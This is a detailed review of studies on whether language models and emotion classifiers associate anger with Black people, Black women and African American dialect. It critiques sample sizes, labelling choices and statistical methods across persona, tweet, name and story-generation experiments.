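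In all three conditions, Llama's refusals divide into 40 percent for Black people, 30 for Asian people, 18 for Latin people and 12 for White people, to within a single refusal, and Gemma's divide in exactly the same way. Real counts would almost never match this closely, so the figures were probably calculated from fixed shares, though the paper presents them as counts. Until someone recounts the refusals, the size of the difference between races is unclear.

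The table also doesn't separate women from men. The researchers mention that the models were more likely to refuse to explain an emotion for Black women, but give only one example, in which Gemma declined to judge a Black woman's feelings from her photograph because such assumptions could reinforce stereotypes. That reply is sensible, but if a model gives it mainly for Black women, its remaining answers may make it look less biased than it is.

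### Skin tone

Kamruzzaman and colleagues also compared photographs of Black people with different skin tones. They used software to sort the faces by shade, then compared three shades, with about 16 women and 16 men in each. For both women and men, the models chose anger most often for the darkest shade and least often for the lightest.

The trend looks stronger for women. The chi-squared statistic for the difference in anger between the darkest and lightest shades is 489 for Black women and 111 for Black men. Because the statistic grows with the square of the difference, the difference for women is up to about twice as large. The models also assigned more sadness to lighter-skinned Black women than to darker-skinned ones, while sadness hardly changed with shade for Black men. The models' answers were thus closer to the general stereotype of women for lighter-skinned women, and closer to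 the angry Black woman stereotype for darker-skinned women.

This is the study's closest match to the stereotype, but 16 faces per shade is a very small sample. Two or three women with slightly stern expressions could produce the trend, and the tests don't account for this because they treat every answer as independent. Changing only the skin tone of the same computer-generated face would be a more convincing experiment.

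A second comparison used Asian, Latin and White faces of the same skin tone. The models chose anger most often for the Latin faces. The appendix lists the test comparing anger for Asian and White faces twice, once as significant (p = 0.0001) and once as not significant (p = 0.13).

### The model as a reader

Okawa, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Hierarchical Emotion Organization in Large Language Models*, had GPT-4o write 20 short scenarios for each of 135 emotion words, without using the word itself. Llama 3.1 405B then read each scenario and completed a sentence such as "As a Black woman, I think the emotion involved in this situation is". The researchers sorted its answers into six broad emotions: love, joy, surprise, anger, sadness and fear. When the prompt didn't mention a group, the model's answers fell under the correct broad emotion 87.1 percent of the time.

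When the model answered as a Black person, it more often mistook sadness for anger. As a low-income woman, it more often mistook other emotions for fear. As a low-income Black woman it made both mistakes, and its overall accuracy was the lowest. The figures below appear to be the share of the model's anger and fear answers that were correct:

| Low-income persona | Anger answers correct | Fear answers correct |
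|---|---|---|
| White man | 80.7% | 57.2% |
| Black man | 76.2% | 53.0% |
| White woman | 80.9% | 47.6% |
| Black woman | 75.3% | 46.2% |

Okawa and colleagues describe these biases as amplified for people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once. But Black women can have the lowest figures because the separate effects of race and gender add up. For anger, the race gap is −5.6 points among women and −4.5 among men, an interaction of only −1.1 points. For fear, the gap is −1.4 among women and −4.2 among men, so the interaction is +2.8 and Black women do slightly better than the sum predicts. Each of these emotions has only a few hundred scenarios, so both interactions could easily be due to chance.

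Income made a much larger difference than race. The share of correct fear answers was 46.2 percent when the prompt described a low-income Black woman and 56.5 percent when it described a high-income Black woman. That gap is 10.3 points, while the race gap among low-income women was 1.4 points. Studies that don't state a person's income may therefore be measuring class as well.

"Correct" here only means that Llama's answer matched the emotion GPT-4o's scenario was meant to convey. People don't always recognise that emotion either. In a test of some of the scenarios, people chose surprise for only 56.4 percent of those meant to convey it. A scenario about a loss may be both sad and infuriating, so anger may also be a reasonable answer.

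More importantly, the test measures how the model predicts a Black woman would read a story, not whether it labels her as angry. In the prompt, she is the reader, and the story may be about anyone. If the model labels a sad story as angry when answering as a Black woman, the cause could be a belief that Black women are quick to see anger, or are angry themselves, but it could also be real differences in how people write about events.

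### The comparison with 60 people

Okawa and colleagues recruited 60 people online. They read one scenario for each of the 135 words and chose among the six broad emotions. Black participants read fear as anger more often than others did, and the model made the same error when answering as a Black person. Women tended to read anger as fear, and so did the model when answering as a woman. The researchers report that these tendencies were stronger in the people than in the model. Women were more accurate overall than men, but the model was less accurate when answering as a woman than as a man.

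The sample was small for comparing groups, with 37 White, 16 Black, four mixed and two Asian participants, and one other person. The researchers still report that Black and White participants were less accurate than Hispanic and Asian ones, a comparison that must depend on a handful of people. They give no separate results for the Black women, who can't have numbered more than 16.

This study is a suitable human baseline for a model that imitates readers, because its participants did nearly the same task. However, they did not say what a Black woman would feel, so the study cannot serve as a baseline for the questions Kamruzzaman and colleagues asked about race. A better comparison would give people the same event with different groups named and ask for the main emotion.

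### Nationality instead of race

*From Anger to Joy* (Kamruzzaman, Al Monsur and colleagues, 2025) tested four models, including GPT-4o-mini and a small version of Llama 3.2, by having them answer as people from 110 countries, such as "a person from Zambia". The models attributed more fear, joy and disappointment to personas from African countries, and more shame to personas from Asia-Pacific countries, than to personas from other regions.

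Anger was not a characteristic answer for African personas, although the race study found that models associated it with Black people. This suggests that the models learned to associate anger with the American racial label and don't automatically extend that association to everyone whom Americans might call Black. But the two studies used different models and kinds of prompts, and nationality is only a loose indicator of race, so the evidence is indirect.

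When the researchers added gender, the models attributed more anger and shame to men and more sadness and fear to women in every region. This familiar gender pattern appeared alongside the regional one. The researchers did not test whether the size of the gender gap varied by region.

They also compared the answers with the emotions that survey respondents from 16 countries reported. The models did well on joy and sadness but worse on anger, where accuracy ranged from 33 percent for Sweden to 66 percent for Malawi. The figures by gender need checking, because adding "male" raised the accuracy for anger by exactly 5 percentage points in 15 of the 16 countries, and separate measurements would normally vary much more.

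Refusals also depended on nationality. Llama refused 6.0 percent of questions for Asia-Pacific countries and between 3.3 and 3.8 percent for the other regions. For North Korea, it refused even questions about happy events, such as a father's return home after a long illness. GPT-4o-mini never refused, so whether refusals are a problem can depend on the model.

### Tests on newer models

Most of the models above are from 2023 to 2025. In *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models*, AlDahoul, Tan and Zaki (2026) tested four more recent ones: GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 4 Scout and Nemotron 3 Nano. The models played people of different races, genders and ages, such as a 25-year-old Black man, and reacted to 600 news headlines, half of them false. They rated their reaction on six scales, one of which ran from calm to angry, so they didn't have to choose between anger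 and other emotions such as fear or unhappiness.

Black personas reacted more negatively than White personas in 82 of the 84 statistically significant comparisons. The pattern also held for headlines unrelated to race and for headlines with a label saying whether they were true. Female personas mostly reacted more negatively than male personas. Because the 82 comparisons cover all six scales and combine women with men, they show that Black personas tend to react more negatively overall, but not how much of this is anger or whether Black women differ from what the separate effects of race and gender predict.

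AlDahoul and colleagues used repetition more effectively than asking the same question 50 times. They ran each prompt six times, once for each possible order of the answers, and kept a rating only if at least four of the six runs agreed. This removes ratings that depend on which answer comes first, a common problem with language models.

*Stereotypically Yours* (2026) tests the interaction of race and gender directly, but for aggressiveness rather than anger. It examined how GPT-5-nano, Qwen 3.5-9B and Ministral-14B portray AI companions of different races and genders. Female companions scored as less aggressive than male ones in all three models, by 12.2, 7.4 and 3.3 points respectively. The effect of race differed considerably between models, and the interactions between race and gender were weaker and less consistent than the separate effects. Ministral had large racial gaps, but mainly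 because it portrayed the White companion as unusually mild, so using only the White companion as a baseline could be misleading. Income again had large effects.

These newer tests all used small, inexpensive models, and the strongest models of late 2026 may answer differently. Researchers could test the stereotype directly by asking those models about the same events for Black and White women and men, having them rate anger separately from other emotions, and reporting the average anger rating and the refusals for each of the four groups.

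## Anger readings of text with Black names or African American dialect

Companies and researchers often use language models and emotion classifiers to label text, for instance to sort complaints or study public opinion. The text may contain a first name or a dialect, though nobody asks the software about race or gender.

### Emotion classifiers in 2023

*Blacks is to Anger as Whites is to Joy?* examined BERT, GPT-2, XLNet and T5, models that are now mainly of historical interest. The researchers first looked at text of the kind the models had learned from. They found sentences containing both an emotion word and a term for Black or White Americans, and counted how often the emotion was anger:

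| Text | Black Americans | White Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 10.7% | 10.4% |
| Books | 17.1% | 15.1% |
| Pages linked from Reddit | 16.5% | 15.1% |
| General web pages | 7.7% | 7.1% |
| Tweets with emotion labels | 52.2% | 22.5% |

The first four rows show almost no difference. The last row shows a large one, but its percentages are consistent with 24 of 46 sentences about Black Americans and 23 of 102 about White Americans, so tweets about one or two news events could account for the difference.

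The researchers then trained each model on about 8,600 of those tweets to choose between anger, fear, joy and sadness, and tested it on three collections of matched sentences, including the Equity Evaluation Corpus. BERT's anger scores did not differ significantly by race in any collection. GPT-2 scored the Black versions higher in all three, but only by 1 or 2 percent on average. T5 scored them about 7 percent higher in sentences that crowdworkers had written about stereotypes, while XLNet scored them higher in some cases and lower in others. These differences rarely changed which emotion a model chose.

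All four models learned from the same imbalanced tweets, but only two showed a fairly consistent bias, so an imbalance in the training text doesn't necessarily produce a biased classifier. The anger results are weaker than the paper's title suggests. The researchers tested race and gender separately, so the study has no result for Black women.

### A first name in a calm introduction

In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) tested 19 much newer models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models read short introductions, such as one in which someone gives their name and says they enjoy quiet moments at home, and answered 39 yes-or-no questions about the person, giving over 4 million answers in total. Each introduction appeared once with a White name and once with a Black, Asian, Arab or Hispanic name of the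 same gender.

When asked whether the person was aggressive, 18 of the 19 models answered yes more often for Black names. The average gap was 1.2 percentage points, and the difference was statistically significant in only one model. When asked whether the person was angry, no model showed a significant difference for Black names. The experiment therefore provides weak evidence that the models associate Black names with aggression, and little evidence that they associate them with anger.

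An oddity in the name lists could help explain why 18 of the 19 models agree, because all the models received the same names in the same introductions. The 4 million answers are also divided among 19 models, 39 questions and four minority groups. Most models judged only about 750 pairs for each question and group, so 1.2 percent amounts to nine pairs.

The models also tended to rate people with Black names as more gossipy and less warm, which fits the Sapphire stereotype. But they rated them as less confident and less ambitious, and only 0.4 points more dominant. The largest gap was in self-discipline, where people with Black names scored 6 points lower.

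Half of the 40 Black names were women's and half were men's, and each was paired with a White name of the same gender. The experiment therefore produced a racial gap for women and another for men, which are the two figures needed to calculate an interaction between race and gender. Törnberg published only the average over women and men. If both genders had equal shares of the pairs, an average of 1.2 points could mean 2.4 for women and zero for men, the reverse, or 1.2 for each. The result for Black women's names is unknown, but anyone could calculate it from the public data, which should contain roughly 6,500 pairs with Black women's names for each question.

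That calculation would have its own problem, because the name lists differ in age as well as gender. The Black women's names include Bessie, Hattie and Mable, which suggest someone elderly, while the men's include Jaylen, Trevon and Devonte. A model might therefore rate Black women as less aggressive than Black men simply because the women's names suggest older people. Software picked the names partly by how close their vectors were to phrases such as "Black American woman", which may also have favoured the names of famous people, such as Aretha and Denzel.

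### The same message in two dialects

In a second experiment, Törnberg wrote 20 short messages in both Standard American English and African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The AAVE versions used up to nine documented features of the dialect, such as double negatives and leaving out "is". All 19 models judged the AAVE versions angry more often, by 15.3 percentage points on average, and the gap was significant in nine of them. Eighteen models also judged the AAVE versions toxic more often, by an average of 9.1 points.

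This is much stronger evidence than the result for names. The significance tests count each pair of messages as one observation, however many times a model answered, so repeated questions do not make the results look more certain than they are. With only 20 pairs, many of the gaps were unsurprisingly not statistically significant.

However, all 20 messages expressed confrontation or frustration. The experiment shows that models attribute more anger to annoyed messages when the writer uses AAVE, but it didn't test calm ones. One of the nine features was "real" as an intensifier, as in "real tired". Adding it would have made the feeling itself stronger wherever the standard version had no intensifier.

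The models also read the messages in batches of ten that mixed the two dialects. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) had models rate the writers of matched tweets and found more bias when a model saw both versions together than when it rated each one alone. The mixed batches may likewise have widened the gap here, in which case it would be smaller for a model that reads one message at a time.

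Törnberg didn't vary the sender's gender, so the 15.3 points could come from an association between the dialect and angry Black men, angry Black women, or neither.

### How to score the dialect in a tweet

Messages written for an experiment may differ from what people really write. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* therefore used 2.7 million tweets that people had posted in Los Angeles County between 2010 and 2014. Since writers mix dialects, the researchers gave each tweet a dialect density, a score for how strongly it shows features of AAVE. They calculated it in four steps:

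1. Software checks the tweet for 15 features. A word search is enough for "ain't" and its other spellings. Other features depend on grammar, such as "be" for a habit ("I be out every Friday") or a missing "is" ("She a nurse"). For three features, the language model GPT-2 compares how predictable the tweet is with how predictable a more standard version would be.
2. The software rescales each feature to run from 0 to 1, using (score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score).
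3. The average of the 15 rescaled scores is the tweet's dialect density.
4. A density of 0.07 or more counts as high.

A tweet with one feature at full strength and none of the others scores 1/15, or 0.067, which is just below the cutoff. A tweet with two such features scores 0.13. A "high-density" tweet may therefore contain only slightly more than one feature of the dialect, and two of the features, the n-word and compounds ending in "-ass", are profane.

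The searches also produce false matches. The pattern for a missing "is", a pronoun followed by an adjective, would also match "it made her happy". Still, density correlated at 0.68 with the share of Black residents in the area a tweet came from, so it seems to reflect a real difference in how people write.

### False positives for anger

The researchers had people label the emotions in 875 of the tweets, about half of them high in density. They used these labels as a reference to calculate each model's false positive rate for anger, which is the share of tweets without anger that the model marks as angry. For SpanEmo, a widely used emotion classifier, the rate was 25 percent for low-density tweets and 60 percent for high-density ones. Three other models had lower rates but a similar or larger relative difference:

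| Model | False positive rate, all tweets | High-density rate divided by low-density rate |
|---|---|---|
| SpanEmo | 37% | 2.3 |
| RoBERTa, trained on Reddit comments | 15% | 2.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12% | 2.8 |
| Latimer | 11% | 2.6 |

Latimer is a version of GPT further trained on oral histories, folk tales and similar texts. For GPT-4o-mini, the two rates are about 7 and 20 percent. That model also missed joy four times as often in high-density tweets as in the others. Two small models, from the DeepSeek and Llama families, agreed with human readers so rarely that their errors provide little evidence about dialect.

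The 60 percent figure depends heavily on the threshold for counting a tweet as angry. SpanEmo scores each emotion from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted anger as present at 0.05 or above. With a more usual threshold of 0.5, far fewer tweets in both groups would count as angry, and the ratio between the groups might rise or fall. But GPT-4o-mini and Latimer assign labels without a threshold and show the same pattern, so the low threshold can't be the whole explanation.

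The published rates also imply that the reference labels mark anger in nearly half of the high-density tweets but in only about one in eight of the others. SpanEmo's overall rate of 37 percent is about a third of the way from 25 to 60, so only about a third of the tweets not labeled angry can be high-density, compared with nearly half of all the tweets. SpanEmo's precision and recall imply that about 28 percent of all the tweets are labeled angry.

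The higher rate of tweets labelled angry in African American dialect isn't evidence that Black people are angrier, because the density score favours tweets with profanity and different people labelled the two halves of the sample. But it does complicate the comparison of false positives. A group with more angry tweets probably also has more borderline ones, which any classifier is more likely to mark as angry. Some of the difference in false positives could therefore appear even if a model treated both dialects alike.

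### Who should supply the reference labels

*Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* measured SpanEmo's false positive rates of 25 and 60 percent against labels from two different sets of readers. The study had 12 readers, including three African Americans who speak AAVE, whom the researchers call the in-group. Only the in-group decided the labels for high-density tweets, because outsiders might misread the dialect. A quarter of those tweets had only one reader, and the rest had two. The other tweets had 3.4 readers on average, drawn from all 12. Scoring both sets of tweets against the in-group's labels alone would remove the difference in who labeled them.

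Black (in-group) readers marked more of almost every emotion, including anger, than the nine out-group readers did in both kinds of tweet. The exception was disgust, which the out-group marked more often in high-density tweets. If the out-group had supplied the labels, fewer tweets would probably have counted as angry, and the models' false positive rates might have been higher. This does not fit well with a simple account in which outsiders see too much anger in the dialect and classifiers reproduce their judgments.

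However, the models agreed more with the out-group than with the in-group about which tweets were angry. The in-group readers also agreed well with each other on anger, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.71, compared with 0.50 for the out-group. On this measure, 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. But three readers who agree with each other may still not represent millions of speakers. The researchers acknowledge this by calling their labels "silver" instead of the usual "gold".

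None of the 12 readers knew what the tweet's writer had felt. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested how much that matters by asking 123 social media users to label the emotions in their own posts. For each of the 729 posts, they also recruited three readers who matched the writer's age group, gender and race, and three who differed in at least two of these. Five language models labelled the posts too.

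Both groups of readers and the models scored low on F1, which combines precision and recall and reaches 1 for perfect labels. The matching readers scored 0.32, the other readers 0.28 and the models 0.40. A shared background helped slightly, but the matching readers shared three characteristics with the writer, so the improvement can't be attributed to race.

Writers' own labels can also be inaccurate. Li and colleagues noticed that some writers labeled their posts "neutral" despite clear signs of emotion. A woman who lives by the strong Black woman ideal might label an angry post "neutral" too, and if a classifier detected her anger, that would count as a false positive.

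The best source of labels depends on the claim. A researcher needs the writers' own labels, despite their flaws, to show that software misidentifies what Black women feel. If the claim is that software misidentifies how a message comes across to its intended audience, readers from that community are the better choice, and there should be many more than three. Labels from outsiders can show only whether the software's output matches an outsider's reading.

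The term "false positive" therefore overstates the certainty of these results. SpanEmo marked anger in 60 percent of the high-density tweets in which one or two Black readers had found none. This is a good reason to distrust the classifier, but it doesn't establish that the writers of the flagged tweets were calm.

### The part played by profanity

*Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* also used regression to estimate how strongly each dialect feature predicted the emotion labels that people and models gave. For the in-group, the strongest predictor was "done" for a completed action, as in "she done left", with an average coefficient of 0.29. Each of the two profane features had a coefficient of only 0.17. For the out-group, the n-word was the strongest predictor, at 0.29. For the models, compounds ending in "-ass" were the strongest predictor, at 0.24, followed by the n-word at 0.20.

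In-group readers can tell a friendly use of the n-word from an insult, which would explain why the word affected them less. However, the coefficients are averages over several emotions and leave out every result that wasn't significant, so they show roughly which features matter but not how much anger each one adds.

For anger alone, the features together explained 20 percent of the variation in labels from the in-group (Black readers), 26 percent in the out-group's, 27 percent in SpanEmo's and 17 percent in GPT-4o-mini's. GPT-4o-mini's anger labels therefore followed the features no more closely than the Black readers' labels did.

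Profanity raises a tweet's density score, so comparing high-density and low-density tweets partly means comparing tweets with and without swearing. A classifier that marks every swear word as anger would produce much of the same gap, whatever it had learned about Black people. That would still harm people who swear in a friendly way, but it would be a different fault from a racial stereotype. Comparing AAVE tweets with equally profane tweets in standard English would help distinguish the two.

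### Anger by neighbourhood

The researchers also mapped the tweets to 272 neighbourhoods and compared the models' anger predictions with census figures. The models tended to predict more anger in neighbourhoods with a higher share of Black residents. The median correlation across models was 0.27, which means that the share of Black residents accounts for about 7 percent of the variation in predicted anger between neighbourhoods.

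Anger correlated more strongly with the share of White residents (−0.51) than with the share of Black residents. If the models were responding specifically to Black residents, one would expect the opposite. The models probably also gave higher anger readings in neighbourhoods where most people are Latino or belong to other groups.

The median leaves out GPT-4o-mini and Latimer, which labelled only 2,500 tweets and gave no significant correlations, but includes the small Llama and DeepSeek models, whose labels barely matched those of any human reader. The correlation isn't purely a measure of error, because the in-group readers also marked many high-density tweets as angry. Still, a city that used such a classifier to map public mood would get a map showing Black neighbourhoods as angrier, and couldn't tell from it how much of the difference came from the software.

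### Studies that add the writer's gender

The Los Angeles study didn't record the writers' gender, and most research on dialect doesn't either. For example, in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained classifiers on five collections of tweets. The classifiers tended to flag African American English as abusive at much higher rates, but the study compared only dialects. Such results can't by themselves support a claim about Black women.

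Two studies combined dialect with gender, though for hate speech and offensive language instead of anger. Tweets don't come with the writer's gender, so both studies used software to guess it from the text. Kim, Ortiz and colleagues (2020), in *Intersectional Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Datasets*, analysed people's labels for about 92,000 tweets. Tweets in African American dialect were up to 3.7 times as likely to be labelled "abusive", with little difference between men and women. Tweets that seemed to be by Black men were up to 77 percent more likely to be labelled "hateful", while those that seemed to be by Black women were only slightly more likely to be.

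Maronikolakis, Baader and Schütze (2022), in *Analyzing Hate Speech Data along Racial, Gender and Intersectional Axes*, examined the same collection, which dates from 2018, and an older one from 2017. They call the milder label "offensive":

| Collection and label | AAVE, women | AAVE, men | Standard English, women | Standard English, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, offensive | 69.4% | 53.8% | 11.4% | 7.6% |
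| 2018, hateful | 8.8% | 27.9% | 2.4% | 5.5% |
| 2017, offensive | 88.0% | 88.5% | 47.8% | 19.4% |
| 2017, hateful | 5.2% | 6.8% | 2.3% | 3.6% |

In the 2018 collection, the dialect gap in offensive labels is 58.0 points among women and 46.2 among men, a difference of 11.8 points. For hateful labels, the gap is 16.0 points lower among women than among men. By these figures, readers more often labeled Black women's tweets offensive and Black men's hateful, which loosely matches the stereotypes of the loud Black woman and the threatening Black man.

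The 2017 collection doesn't repeat the first result. Its interaction for offensive labels is −28.9 points, mainly because people had labelled so many of the AAVE tweets offensive that the rates for women and men could differ only slightly. A third collection doesn't help settle the question, because its percentages for Black women can't come from the 240 texts the paper lists for them, though they could come from as few as 18.

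A more basic weakness is that the classifiers used by Kim and colleagues guessed gender correctly about 70 percent of the time. If the errors were random and equally common for both genders, they would shrink a real difference between women and men to about 40 percent of its size, so the true gender difference in "abusive" labels could be larger than the small one measured.

The mistakes may well not be random. If the software has learned to associate hostile words with men, it will tend to classify a Black woman's hostile tweet as a man's. Hateful tweets would then look male because of the method, and the Black women's group would lose the tweets that readers judged most harshly. Maronikolakis and colleagues used only predictions made with fairly high confidence, which raised their classifier's precision to almost 80 percent but could make this problem worse, because the most stereotypical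 tweets are the easiest to classify.

Asking writers for their race and gender avoids having to guess them. Li and colleagues did this and aimed for about ten people in each combination of age group, race and gender, but they had too few posts to analyse any one group reliably. With a larger collection of the same kind, a researcher could take the posts whose writers say they weren't angry and directly compare how often a model marks anger for Black women, Black men, White women and White men.

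## Emotions in descriptions and stories that models write

Language models, unlike classifiers, can write text as well as judge it. A model can write a story in which a Black woman loses her temper, even if the prompt didn't ask about her emotions. Descriptions and stories are closer to everyday use than one-word answers about emotion, but they are harder to score because the researcher has no fixed list of answers to count.

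### Finding the words that set a group apart

Researchers usually ask a model for the same kind of text about each group many times, then look for words that are unusually common in one group's texts. Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023) did this in *Marked Personas*. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to imagine being, for example, a Black woman and describe themselves, or simply to describe such a person. They covered 15 groups: women, men and nonbinary people of five races or ethnicities. They used six prompts per group and collected 15 answers to each, which gave them 90 descriptions per group from each model, or 2,700 in total.

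The title refers to an idea from linguistics. People say "a woman doctor" but rarely "a man doctor", so "woman" is marked and "man" is the unstated default. The study treats White people and men as the defaults and looks for words that distinguish every other group from them.

Dividing one group's word count by another's works badly for rare words, since a word that appears once in one set and never in the other gives an infinite ratio. Cheng and colleagues instead used weighted log-odds, a method that political scientists developed to compare the speeches of rival parties. For each word, it computes

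δ = log[(y₁ + a) / (n₁ + A − y₁ − a)] − log[(y₂ + a) / (n₂ + A − y₂ − a)]

Here y₁ and y₂ are the word's counts in the two sets of texts, and n₁ and n₂ are the total numbers of words. The method adds A imaginary words to each set, of which a are the word in question, in the proportion found in a background collection. This pulls the estimates for rare words towards the background rate. Dividing δ by its approximate standard error gives a z-score:

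z = δ / √(1/(y₁ + a) + 1/(y₂ + a))

Suppose the descriptions of Black women and of White people each contain 10,000 words, and A is 1,000. "Strength" appears 40 times for Black women and 10 times for White people, and a is 2. The odds are then 42/10,958 and 12/10,988, so δ is 1.26. The standard error is √(1/42 + 1/12), or 0.33, so z is about 3.8, which is above the 1.96 threshold the study uses to count a word as distinctive.

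| Invented example | Black women | White people | δ | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "strength" | 40 | 10 | 1.26 | 3.8 |
| "furious" | 4 | 1 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| Five anger words together | 20 | 5 | 1.32 | 2.7 |

"Furious" is also four times as common for Black women, but it is too rare to pass the test. If a model uses several words for anger, such as "furious", "irritated" and "annoyed", each word can fail the test even though they would pass as a group. So a list of distinctive words that includes none for anger is weak evidence that anger is equally common for every group.

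For a combination such as Black women, a word has to pass two comparisons, one with all White people and one with all men. If "strength" appeared 35 times in 10,000 words about men, its z-score in the comparison with men would be only about 0.6, and it would no longer be on the list.

A word can pass both comparisons without showing an interaction between race and gender. For example, a word might appear 10 times per 10,000 words for White men, 20 times for White women, 20 times for Black men and 30 times for Black women. With 10,000 words per group, it passes both comparisons with a z-score of about 2.6. But the race gap is 10 for both women and men, so the effects of race and gender just add up.

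The z-scores also understate the uncertainty, because they count repeated words in one description, and similar answers to one prompt, as independent evidence.

### Strength and resilience instead of anger

The words that distinguished descriptions of Black women in *Marked Personas* included "strength" and "resilience", along with words about beauty and hair. The paper highlights no word for anger, and the portrayal is much closer to the strong Black woman stereotype than to Sapphire, the stereotype of the angry Black woman.

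Cheng and colleagues also compared the models' descriptions with ones people had written in response to a similar instruction. They used a list of words that psychologists had collected as stereotypes of Black people. The models used more of these words than the people did, but only ones that aren't negative, such as "tall" and "athletic". Words such as "violent" and "dangerous" never appeared in the models' descriptions.

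The same pattern appeared in fiction. GPT-3.5 wrote 30 stories about each group, and the words "determined", "dreams" and "worked hard" distinguished the stories about marked groups, especially women of colour. Apart from identity labels, the only distinctive words in the stories about default groups were neutral ones such as "town" and "shop".

### Whether a flattering portrait can be a stereotype

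Cheng and colleagues argue that praise for resilience is itself harmful. People need resilience only when something has gone wrong, so a model that keeps describing Black women as resilient presents hardship as a normal part of their lives. It also attributes their coping to their nature, which draws attention away from what they have to cope with. The modern Sapphire stereotype similarly treats a response to circumstances as a trait.

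A separate problem is that descriptions of one group can be too alike. If a model describes nearly every Black woman as strong, but describes White women as shy, funny, vain or bored, the Black women seem less individual, even if each description is positive. Log-odds can't measure this, since 40 uses of "strength" could come from 40 descriptions or from eight. The share of descriptions that use the word at least once would be more informative.

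A sceptic can object that on this reasoning any difference counts as bias. An angry Black woman fits the Sapphire stereotype, a strong one fits the "strong Black woman" stereotype, and an obedient one fits the mammy stereotype. If the model describes Black and White women identically, a critic can accuse it of ignoring race. No output would then count as unbiased, so calling a model biased would give no information about it.

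The objection is a serious one for this method, because the researcher interprets the differences only after finding them. If 2,000 fairly common words were tested and none really differed, about 50 would still pass a single comparison by chance. Requiring words to pass two comparisons removes many of these, but a researcher who knows the literature on stereotypes could probably find a meaning for several of the rest.

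This objection is weaker for "strength" and "resilience", because writers described the strong Black woman long before anyone tested language models for this stereotype. A stricter study would choose its words in advance and compare the model's text with what Black women write about themselves. If they mention strength as often as the model does, the model is imitating them rather than exaggerating. The human-written descriptions in *Marked Personas* don't settle this, because the writers were imagining an identity that often wasn't their own.

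Some of the difference may come from the prompt, because it names the group. A prompt that mentions neither race nor gender would show what the model writes without that cue.

### Half a million stories without a stated race

For *Language Models Generate Widespread Intersectional Biases*, Shieh, Vassel and colleagues asked ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 and PaLM 2 to write stories of up to 100 words about Americans at school, at work and in close relationships. Between August and November 2023, each model wrote 1,000 stories for each of 100 prompts, for a total of 500,000.

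Half of the prompts involved no difference in power, such as one about a student who excels in science. The other half gave one character more power than another, such as a star student who mentors a struggling one. The researchers inferred each character's gender from pronouns and similar words, and race from the first name. They counted race in fractions based mainly on Florida voter records. Because 83.1 percent of people named Sarah in those records are White, each Sarah counts as 0.831 of a White character, and the rest is assigned to other groups.

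They then computed a subordination ratio, which is a group's share of the weaker roles divided by its share of the stronger ones. If Black women were 3 percent of the struggling students and 2 percent of the star students, their ratio would be 1.5. The median ratios across the five models are:

| Stories about | Black women | White women | Black men | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School | 0.26 | 0.25 | 3.78 | 2.25 |
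| Work | 1.34 | 1.14 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Relationships | 0.98 | 0.73 | 1.28 | 1.18 |

The models mostly cast women of both races as the star student and men as the struggling one. In stories about work, they reversed the roles, and Black women were somewhat more likely than White women to be the person who needs help. Race and gender didn't interact consistently across models. In the work stories, the proportional race gap was larger among women than among men in the two ChatGPT models, about equal in Claude 2.0, and smaller in Llama 2 and PaLM 2.

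The paper's abstract reports that models are "hundreds to thousands of times" more likely to omit or subordinate minority characters, but that range doesn't describe Black women. The only ratio above 1,000 is for Latino boys in Claude 2.0's school stories. When Shieh and colleagues gave more weight to names that clearly signal a race, the ratios for Black women ranged from 0.02 to 2.7, and many of those above 1 were not statistically significant.

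The fractional counts also make the table above harder to interpret. Sarah appears 82,457 times in the three kinds of role, and each appearance adds a little to the total for Black women. Black women's ratios therefore largely reflect how the models portray characters called Sarah or Emily, which may be why they are so close to White women's.

Names that are clearly Black women's rarely appeared. The most common, Amari, appeared 1,430 times, all in PaLM 2's stories and nearly always as a good student. PaLM 2 used Keisha eight times and Claude 2.0 used Tamika three times, always in the weaker role. In stories without a difference in power, Black characters of both genders appeared at 38 to 72 percent of their share of the American population. Models that choose their own characters therefore seldom write about an identifiable Black woman, whatever her mood.

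Two of the study's researchers coded 24 stories for three stereotypes, none of which concerns anger: the White rescuer, the permanent foreigner and the "noble savage". The study didn't measure which feelings the models gave to each group. The example of a Black character is Jamal, an unemployed father who is amazed at how hard a White social worker fights for him. Priya, a new employee from India, is grateful to her mentor. The one openly bad-tempered character is Ahmed, an Egyptian student whom ChatGPT 4 calls "cantankerous", but a single adjective isn't enough to show that the models tend to write minority characters this way.

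All 500,000 stories are public, so another researcher could count the emotion words. Some prompts make anger quite likely, including those about a cashier who catches a thief, a cook who criticises a student and a person who orders a partner to do the chores. However, the stories contain too few Black women's names to support a comparison, so new stories with assigned names would work better.

### When one model describes and another draws

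Developers increasingly connect models, so that one works from what another has produced. A weak association could grow at each step, or a new one could appear. Dogan, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models*, tested this with a loop of pictures and text:

1. LLaVA-NeXT, a model that reads images, looks at a photograph and describes the person's emotion or activity in at most 50 to 60 words.
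2. Stable Diffusion 3.5, an image generator, draws a new picture from that description alone.
3. LLaVA-NeXT labels the apparent gender, age and race of the person in the new picture.

The researchers started with close-up photographs of faces from the RAF-DB collection and photographs of everyday scenes from the PHASE collection. The main experiments ran the loop only once because further rounds changed little.

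In the 867 angry close-ups, the share of people who appeared Black rose from 4.73 to 7.27 percent, or from about 41 pictures to 63. In the 687 angry close-ups that the paper breaks down by gender, the share of women rose from 34 to 84 percent. Dogan and colleagues say both increases are consistent with older stereotypes, and cite a 2016 law review article by Jones and Norwood on the trope of the angry Black woman.

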